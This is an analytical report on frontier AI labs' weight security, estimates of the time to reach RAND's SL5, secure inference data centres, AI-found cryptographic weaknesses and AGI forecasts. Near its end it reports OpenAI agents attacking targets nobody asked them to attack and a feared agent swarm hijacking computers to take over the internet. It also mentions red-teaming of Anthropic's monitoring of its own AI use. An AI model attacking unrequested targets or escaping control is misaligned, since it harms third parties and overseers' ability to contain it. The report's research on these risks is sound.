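Some labs have started to restrict what their staff know. NBC Los Angeles reported in March 2025 that Anthropic planned several clearance levels, role-based permissions, insider-risk training and sweeps of its offices for hidden listening devices. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI had also moved some technology onto offline computers, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved connections to the internet. These restrictions are mild by government standards, and both companies kept releasing models quickly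 while introducing them. This suggests a lab can change some habits within months, although neither example shows how much protection the changes gave.

### Progress since 2025

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, citing Reuters, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said Reuters could not verify it. Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined both labs' defences, said neither was fully at SL3.

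The two leading labs therefore seem to have gained at most about one level in 18 months, and possibly much less. The comparison is rough because Thiergart's estimate was informal and covered the whole industry, and news accounts of the later assessments don't identify who made them or which version of RAND's benchmarks they used.

Anthropic's own account also suggests slow progress. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company's weight security was at ASL-3 in May 2025 and still there in August 2026. According to the report, these protections are meant to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so this exclusion may help explain why Anthropic's security was rated just below that level. Anthropic says no frontier developer yet meets the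 higher standard.

A lab can also work hard on security without reaching a higher security level. In the August report, Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. It also expects attackers to improve faster than defences as models become more capable. As it blocks other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training a rival on the model's answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

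At one level every 18 months, the two labs would reach SL4 around mid-2028 and SL5 around the end of 2029. Those dates are probably too early unless the labs work faster, because the upper levels require buildings and chips that take a long time to produce, as well as defences against much stronger attackers. But the labs could speed up. An Israeli news report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"), quotes an Anthropic spokperson as saying that the company had moved dozens of employees to security work, strictly limited use of its development computers and delayed its next training run. Management can evidently redirect staff when it is willing to lose some output.

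Experts disagree about how much of the delay is the companies' fault. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen emphasised that companies need government help, such as classified threat assessments, and that isolating systems and limiting staff access could slow development. Neuberger's criticism seems stronger for SL3, because RAND designed its plan to be feasible within a year and most of the basic measures have been public since 2024. At higher levels, Rosen has a good case, since only the government can grant access to its intelligence.

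### What outsiders can check

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies or from leaks. Anthropic's August report is unusually candid, but the company redacted caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls without identifying which six. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions also prevent readers from telling whether a control covers every copy of the weights or only some. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's claims to the Financial Times, reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), that model security is a main priority and that the company uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

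Public goals are easier to track, but they may not measure security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. But launching a project doesn't protect anything until the research succeeds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company says its goals are not hard commitments.

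An outsider with access can find problems that staff have missed. A member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors at its suppliers who had obtained a key to unreleased models. The contractors did not get the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

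Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports. It didn't request one for the August report. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal systems to assess their models and safeguards.

RAND's list of 262 controls could give such evaluators specific things to inspect. In 2024 RAND said its security benchmarks were guidelines and shouldn't be part of a compliance regime, but a later RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards and what the AI industry could learn from them. An inspector could confirm fairly quickly that a lab requires two people to approve access to the weights, but finding out whether an attacker could get around that rule would take an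 authorised attempt to steal the weights.

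## How long would the whole job take?

Published estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about two years to about five. Some are forecasts of how long the work would take, while others are targets or deadlines. None includes a task-by-task schedule.

### The published estimates

The longest and oldest estimate is from RAND (2024), which wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed to stop the most capable states "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". The figure appears in the study's summary as an example, and RAND doesn't derive it. In the chapter on the security levels, RAND gives no figure for SL5 and says only that it was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Part of the five years was for developing new equipment, such as a sealed device that would hold a model's weights and answer queries without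 releasing them, much like the modules that banks use to guard cryptographic keys.

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the effort needed to happen in one to two years, because human-level AI might be less than two years away. Thiergart also said the effort was probably about three years late. The first number is a deadline and the second is a delay, but adding them suggests the work would take four to five years at an ordinary pace, close to RAND's example. This reads a lot into an offhand remark, and Thiergart also thought success was still possible with enough effort. At the time, the SL5 Task Force aimed to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028.

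By March 2026 the target had become 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues describe the goal as optionality, meaning a lab has prepared the slow parts and can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab that gained this option at the end of 2029 and used it immediately might therefore not reach SL5 until mid-2030.

The shortest figure is two to three years. It comes from Nevo, who wrote in 2025 that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and who proposed a national sprint to change that. The figure assumes that the White House coordinates several agencies and that the government pays much of the bill, so it estimates what a determined government could do, not what labs will do by themselves.

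| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Five years, as an example | Developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable states |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Needed in one to two years; about three years late | A deadline and a judgement of how far behind the work is |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years | A proposed government-led programme to make SL5 available |
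| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months | A target for having the option, then the time to switch it on |

These estimates are not independent. Nevo led the RAND study, Thiergart co-leads the task force, and the task force took its security levels from RAND, so the estimates' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But these groups have talked to the people who would have to do the work. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors, though that doesn't mean they endorse the dates.

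None of the estimates gives a separate date for SL4. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some measures at the top levels might take years to prepare.

The estimated finish date also depends on when the work starts. If the main work began in mid-2024, five years would end in mid-2029, which fits the task force's target. But in August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote that no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5. A full five years from January 2027 would end in January 2032. That is probably too pessimistic, because the task force and RAND have already done some of the planning.

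### RAND's design for running trained models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a strategy for building SL5 data centres and says they can be built today with proven technology. This seems to contradict the longer estimates, but these data centres only do inference, which means running models that are already trained.

Inference is much easier to isolate than training, because the weights go in once and after that only requests have to enter and answers have to leave. RAND's design divides the facility into separate zones, so an attacker who breaks into the computers that receive requests has not yet reached the ones that hold the weights.

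One-way links called data diodes carry information between the zones. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so an attacker who controls all the software at the receiving end still can't send anything back along the fibre.

Answers still have to leave, and a thief might try to send pieces of the weights out with them. The components that pass messages between zones therefore have to do exactly what their designers intended. RAND calls for formal verification of the rules for these exchanges, meaning a mathematical proof that they meet their specification instead of only tests on examples. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, so it helps that the design leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need. Keeping the software fixed also makes it harder for an attacker to slip in malicious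 code through an update, and saves engineers from repeatedly redoing the proofs.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Steve Comer of RAND and security consultant William Young, describes what appears to be the same design. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre has to perform, and removed whatever was unnecessary. They came to think of the data centre as a factory, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility improves security only up to a point. Their design has no networking and few people on site, and it tightly restricts what physical goods can enter. It runs intermittently and tolerates delays.

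All this makes the facility much less useful than an ordinary data centre. A lab can't use it to train a model, and because the software is fixed, researchers can do little to modify a model or try out new ways of running it. Slow answers would rule out many commercial products. A model with so little connectivity can't browse the web or operate a customer's software. RAND says these constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

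The facility also protects only the copy of the model inside it. The lab trained that model somewhere else, and a state that stole the weights from the training cluster would have no reason to attack the secure site.

The statement that such a facility can be built today means that work could start today. According to a RAND passage quoted by IFP, the design uses off-the-shelf computing hardware and needs no fundamental research breakthroughs. But RAND also urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so much work remains before one opens. The five years mentioned in the passage is how long the facility should keep its contents safe once it is running, and is unrelated to the five years in RAND's 2024 study. The passage covers protection against theft and tampering, but not availability under attack, which the SL5 draft also requires.

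The facility would be small as well. IFP gives RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. By comparison, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus at $32 billion, about a hundred times as much as the enterprise-scale version. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

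So the longer estimates can still be right for a lab that wants to train models and do research at SL5, but RAND's new design makes them look too long for inference alone. In 2024 RAND thought that serving a model to users at SL5 needed more research and development. Two years later it has a design that can do this without more research and development, for users who can accept the restrictions.

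RAND's design would use existing hardware despite its weak protection against a compromised host, presumably because the design isolates the whole facility and so relies less on each chip's own security. If the same approach worked for training, labs might not have to wait for new chips. Isolation would be harder for training, though, because researchers constantly change the code and the machines need a steady supply of new data.

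### How long large buildings take

Construction records are a useful check on these estimates, since a secure data centre can hardly be quicker to build than an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of power capacity, though some of the completion dates were still projections when it was published. xAI projected that its Colossus 2 site would take 12 months. Epoch estimates that construction at Stargate Abilene takes around two years, with a few thousand workers.

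The full lead time is longer than these figures because Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or local permits show that workers have begun clearing land or building. By then the company has already chosen the site, done at least some of the design, and probably spent months arranging the power supply. Epoch also stops counting when the campus reaches 1 gigawatt, even if more buildings are still going up.

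Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which is probably too little time for SL5. It is enough to install the racks and connect the network in an ordinary data centre, but a secure one also has to pass an inspection, and if the shielding leaks, the builders may have to remove equipment to find the gap.

A bigger difficulty is that 1 gigawatt may not be enough. IFP cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, and a lab can't easily divide protected training between sites. Epoch's range doesn't cover how long it takes to build a site that large.

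Classified government buildings can take much longer than planned. The US National Security Agency broke ground on its Utah data centre in January 2011. In October 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that repeated electrical failures had delayed its opening by a year. The site was designed for about 65 megawatts, a small fraction of the power a modern AI campus needs.

The new US embassy building in Moscow took far longer. Construction began in 1979, but the Americans stopped work in 1985 because Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure. The building opened in 2000, after contractors had replaced its top floors. These cases are famous because they went wrong, and few projects have to rely on an adversary's construction workers. But the embassy shows that fixing a security flaw can take longer than the original construction, which is a reason to vet suppliers and builders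 from the beginning.

### A worked example

The total time depends on which tasks can run in parallel. Suppose a lab decides to build an SL5 training site and needs chips, a building, software and vetted staff before it can test the whole system. This table uses invented durations to show how the calculation works.

| Work | Invented duration | How late it could run without delaying the project |
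|---|---|---|
| Chips: 6 months to agree requirements, 12 to design, 18 to manufacture | 36 months | Not at all |
| Building | 30 months | 6 months |
| Software | 24 months | 12 months |
| Vetting staff | 18 months | 18 months |
| Joint testing, once everything else is ready | 6 months | Not at all |

If the lab did these jobs one after another, they would take 114 months, or nine and a half years. But different teams can do the first four at the same time. The chips arrive last, after 36 months, and six months of joint testing bring the total to 42 months. The chips and the testing are therefore the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks.

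In this example, the project finishes sooner only if the critical path gets shorter. If the lab built its data centre in 12 months, the pace xAI projected for Colossus 2, the project would still take 42 months. If the vendor delivered the chips a year early, the project would finish only six months sooner, because the lab would then be waiting for the building.

The total depends heavily on the assumption about chips. If the chips took 48 months instead of 36, about as long as NVIDIA needed for its first chip with confidential computing, the total would rise to 54 months, or four and a half years, which is close to RAND's 2024 figure. If existing chips were good enough, the building would become the slowest part and the total would fall to 36 months, the upper end of Nevo's range. Whether SL5 needs new chips might therefore explain much of the gap between the published estimates, although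 none of the sources breaks its estimate down this way.

A lab that started the 42-month plan in January 2027 would have all the parts by January 2030 and finish testing in July 2030. The six months of testing roughly match the time the task force allows for switching SL5 on. So this lab would gain the option to switch SL5 on in January 2030, just after the task force's 2028/2029 window ends.

The example optimistically treats the four streams as independent. Architects need to know the size, weight and cooling needs of the racks, which depend on the chips. If they wait six months for the lab and the vendor to agree on requirements, the building also finishes in month 36. The total stays at 42 months, but any further delay to the building would extend it. If the software team then needs three months with the real chips before joint testing can begin, the total becomes 45 months.

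Parallel work also makes delays more likely than they seem, because the testing can't start until all four streams are finished. If each stream has an 80 percent chance of finishing by month 36, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four finish by then is only 41 percent.

RAND nevertheless supports working in parallel. It normally advises labs to put one security level properly in place before investing in the next, but a lab that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slow parts of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. Otherwise, it would have to add the time for SL3 and SL4 to the start of its schedule.

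### What could delay the work

Six months may be too short to agree on requirements. The SL5 standard and the NIST analysis by Guo and Tomlinson both came out in 2026 as drafts. A lab could start building before the requirements are final, but a later change to the shielding could force it to redo finished work. If it waits, the delay adds to the schedule. The lab may be able to make its own decisions faster. Comer and Young say that executives who agree on a security strategy early can settle in two days what might otherwise take two months.

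Getting power and permits could delay construction by years. According to IFP, a Department of Energy review found that new transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A lab can avoid some of this delay by choosing a site with power already available or by generating its own, but few such sites will be suitable for the largest training runs.

Local opposition has also grown. IFP reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres, and that Texas has halted new grid approvals until it completes an audit. Lordstown, Ohio, where one Stargate site is located, has banned future data centres. Companies can also change their plans after getting a permit. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that OpenAI pulled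 out of an expansion at the Stargate site in Abilene after construction began there.

Equipment could also arrive late. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warned in 2025 that China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres use, and might quietly slow deliveries if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A lab could buy from other countries instead, which would also be safer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government discourage companies from buying data centre components from China. But more buyers would then compete for the remaining suppliers' output, so deliveries might slow anyway, at least until those suppliers expand.

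Companies also lose money when a data centre opens late. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grew in proportion to size, it would exceed $5 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. A company would therefore have a strong reason to open on time rather than wait another year for better shielding.

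All the schedules depend on somebody committing to the work, and RAND said in 2024 that it was unclear whether this would happen without outside encouragement. A chip vendor is unlikely to reserve space in a design for a feature that no customer has promised to buy. In the worked example, each month a lab waits to make that promise delays the finish by a month, even if the building, the software and the vetting are on schedule.

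## Can AI speed up the work, or will it help attackers more?

The published estimates of two to five years don't specify how much of the engineering AI would do. If AI can write, test and repair software several times faster than people, lead times based on past projects are probably too long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But attackers can use AI too, and the flaws they find could force engineers to redo finished work.

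### What AI already does for defenders

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this representative of what AI-driven searches find across the industry. So a company that controls its own code can fix very large numbers of flaws. But the figure is hard to convert into months saved, because it gives a trivial wrong setting the same weight as a serious vulnerability and leaves out any issues that are still open.

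Anthropic is also using Claude to help replace software from outside suppliers, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Programs often include a whole outside library to use one or two functions, and anyone who tampers with the library can get into those programs. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends that a company have a model rewrite only the functions the company uses when a small library looks poorly maintained. The company then has less code to defend and one fewer supplier to check, but it has to maintain the new code without outside users who might spot mistakes.

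AI can also find code that strangers shouldn't be able to reach. Anthropic had Claude search 25 large open-source projects for such code, including OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that OpenSSH's developers responded with a version that puts about 20 percent of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. This reduces the risk from every flaw in that code, including undiscovered ones.

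Formal proofs could rule out whole classes of flaws, but they have been too slow to write for most software. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on roughly 9,000 lines of code. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines.

AI may greatly reduce the work needed. In November 2026 Google's Cogentic, a system of AI agents, wrote a 54-page proof about how quickly a computer can factor large numbers. It also translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) says the system needed no human help after the first prompt.

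That proof was about mathematics, where the statement to prove is usually clear. For software, somebody first has to write down exactly what the program should do, and a proof doesn't protect against anything this specification leaves out, or against a chip's stray signals or a bribed employee. RAND's inference design, which needs proofs mainly for small components, might benefit sooner than a lab's sprawling research code.

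### Why faster engineering might save only six months

Suppose AI makes software and chip design four times faster in the hypothetical 42-month project. The software then takes 6 months instead of 24. The chips take 27 months instead of 36, because design shrinks from 12 months to 3, but agreeing on requirements still takes 6 months and manufacturing still takes 18. The building becomes the slowest part, at 30 months. With six months of joint testing, the project takes 36 months instead of 42.

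| Assumption | Software | Chips | Building | Joint testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 42 months |
| Software and chip design four times faster | 6 | 27 | 30 | 6 | 36 months |
| Software and chip design instant | 0 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 36 months |
| Four times faster, and building 6 months shorter | 6 | 27 | 24 | 6 | 33 months |
| The same, with joint testing halved | 6 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 30 months |

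Even instant software and chip design would save only six months. To save more, AI would have to shorten the physical work.

In construction, AI could help most with design, paperwork and scheduling. It could design the shielding, check that pipes and cables don't collide, draft permit applications, and reschedule crews when a delivery is late. It might also simulate how radio waves leak around a door before anyone installs it. But crews would still have to wait for concrete to cure and electrical transformers to arrive, and an inspector would still have to measure the finished room.

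Chip manufacturing is similarly hard to speed up, because a wafer spends months going through hundreds of steps, and better software can't make most of them much faster. AI could still save time by catching design mistakes before tapeout, because a faulty first batch means making the chips again.

Joint testing is probably easier to shorten. AI agents can try many attacks in parallel around the clock, and each month saved shortens the whole project by a month. But if the agents find a gap in a wall, builders still have to close it.

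AI might help most if it led to a research breakthrough on a problem that has no schedule, such as screening training data for hidden attacks.

### Attackers have the same tools

A model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months, compared with every seven for software development. If those rates held throughout a 36-month project, which is a big assumption, cybersecurity abilities would grow about 150-fold and software development abilities about 35-fold. Trends like these usually describe the length of the tasks AI can complete, so 150-fold growth wouldn't mean 150 times as many break-ins.

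The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, according to CyberScoop. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

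Mythos Preview can also turn a flaw into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) describes such an attack on wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The attack would have let someone forge the certificates that identify a bank's website, but a patch now blocks it.

This growth could change what each security level requires. If AI lets a small criminal group find previously unknown software flaws on its own, the measures RAND chose for SL3 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant for. Nevo expects AI to help less-resourced attackers in particular. A lab that spent three years working through a fixed list of measures might therefore finish the list without reaching the security level it was aiming for.

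Physical limits are more durable than software defenses. If an AI finds a new flaw in a weight enclave's software, the bandwidth cap still limits how fast it can copy out the weights. Better AI attackers therefore make isolated networks and shielded buildings more valuable, but the buildings are among the parts of the work that AI speeds up least.

AI systems working inside the protected network can also act as insiders, so a lab has to restrict and monitor them as it does its staff.

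### How a new weakness can restart the clock

Code-breaking suits AI agents particularly well. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that the goals are exact and the feedback is immediate, because a recovered key either works or it doesn't. The paper also says that language models still get stuck on hard problems unless people build specialised tools around them.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, had found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA that need fewer resources than earlier ones. RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number, here 1024 bits long, into its prime factors.

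The first attack forges signatures. Many systems add fixed data to a message before signing it, to make forgery harder. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the agents showed that this padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Their method improves on the best known attack by a factor of 1,600 and takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The second attack shares the work of factoring across many keys of the same length, so each additional key takes about 30 times less work.

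*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so a lab with modern systems loses little. The bigger worry is equipment that nobody can easily update. Researchers at the same two institutions had already found a way to attack RSA without padding. Unpadded RSA is still present in many smart cards and in hardware modules that guard keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The attacker has to query the device billions of times, so the attack isn't easy.

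The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave a more serious warning on 2 December 2026, when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption immediately. It said discoveries by AI companies, alongside advances in quantum computing, posed a significant threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They withheld the methods, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are also meant to resist quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

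The warning matters for lead times mainly because of hardware. The first part of an accelerator's check on its firmware signature is usually built permanently into the chip so that an attacker can't replace it. But anyone who breaks the signature method can forge the manufacturer's signature, load their own firmware and make the chip report that nothing is wrong. The manufacturer may then be unable to fix the check with an update. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an NSA warning that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement".

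Suppose a weakness like this were discovered in month 30 of the AI-accelerated project, just as the builders finished and with the chips already on site. Even with AI's help, the vendor would need 3 months to redesign the chips and 18 to manufacture replacements, which would arrive in month 51. Joint testing would end in month 57 instead of month 36, a delay of 21 months, which is more than three times what AI had saved.

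Most weaknesses would take less work to fix. A lab might keep using the old chips behind its air gap for a while, since an attacker would first have to get forged firmware to them. Many network servers need only new settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. But if the two encryption devices that the SL5 draft puts in series use the same mathematics, one discovery could defeat both.

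A buyer can also leave room for later changes. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants systems to have enough spare processing power and memory to run future algorithms. This is sensible because the post-quantum algorithms may themselves need replacing. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model found the attack. It poses no practical threat, but Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* says Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of that mathematics.

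### Are defenders slower to adopt AI?

Nevo argued in 2025 that attackers can quickly use new AI tools to exploit existing flaws, while defenders often have to evaluate a tool, get approval, coordinate with others and deploy it to critical systems. Attackers can also tolerate more failures, because a failed attack may do them little harm, while a bad patch can take down a service that customers depend on.

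Open-source software is good evidence for this claim. By 30 November 2026 Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the others may have been found too recently to be patched. But Anthropic had already called the projects' maintainers a major bottleneck in May, and in January 2027 it plans to move to a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, instead of the usual 90 days. Large companies struggle as well. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as unable to fix the flaws fast enough.

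Inside a single AI company, defenders can adopt AI much faster. Anthropic says that Claude's security reviews of new projects saved most of its application security team's time, and that teams may now approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk low enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. By comparison, the US government's deadline for federal systems is 2030, and British guidance gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

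Defenders also sometimes find flaws first. An Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate for standardization. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because so many new standards are still under review.

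That head start lasts only while the models and the weaknesses found with them stay secret. A state could steal an unreleased model and use it to look for the same weaknesses, or steal the researchers' notes and read about them directly. Labs rated at or just below SL3 can't count on preventing either theft.

Nevo's claim is therefore convincing where a fix depends on outsiders, and much less so where one company controls the code, since a lab can have Claude rewrite a library this week. But a lot of the slow work for SL5 depends on outsiders, including chip vendors, construction firms and government agencies, and a lab can't make a supplier reopen a finished chip design.

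## When will AI need this level of protection?

SL5 will be needed once a model is valuable enough that a leading state might spend years and up to a billion dollars attacking it. Most forecasters talk about AGI, but the arrival of automated AI research is probably a better guide to when that will happen. The hacking ability of current models may already justify SL5.

### AGI, hacking ability and automated research

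AGI is a poor trigger for this level of protection because a model could be worth stealing before it qualifies as AGI. Most definitions require a system to match people across the whole range of cognitive work. A model that was excellent at AI research but very poor at law wouldn't meet them, yet a rival state would still badly want it.

AI's hacking ability has arrived sooner. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on how AI speeds up AI development. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. If the US government wants these models for hacking, its rivals presumably do too.

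A lab also has to contain such a model. In September, after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers.

Still, a model's hacking ability is a better argument for SL3 or SL4 than for SL5. A state that can mount an SL5 operation already has skilled hackers and a stock of undisclosed software flaws, so a stolen model would add less to its abilities than to a criminal gang's. SL3 is probably needed already.

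Automated research is a stronger reason for SL5 because the benefits of stealing an AI that can do it compound. Such an AI can help build its own successor, whereas a stolen hacking tool loses value as defenders patch the flaws it finds. This is also Thiergart and colleagues' main argument for SL5.

This milestone will arrive gradually, though. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses "Automated Coder" for an early stage, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A model at that stage would already speed up a thief's research, so a lab that waited for full automation before securing its models would be late.

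### The forecasts and what they mean

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

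Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, uses the term only for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, predicts the automation of AI research directly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

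OpenAI has set a goal, which is different from a forecast. It wants an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The table compares the dates. For full AGI, it adds Legg's three to six years to 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
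| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50 percent chance by 2028 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
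| Shane Legg | Full AGI | About 2031 to 2034 |

Anthropic called AI that designs its own successor plausible but not inevitable, and gave no date for it. It thought that in the near future AI would most likely do much of the development work while people chose the research directions and judged the results. The SL5 draft, however, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building the next generation.

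### How one assessment moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so if that guess is right, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

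This speed-up surprised the forecasters. Under their most aggressive model, it had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

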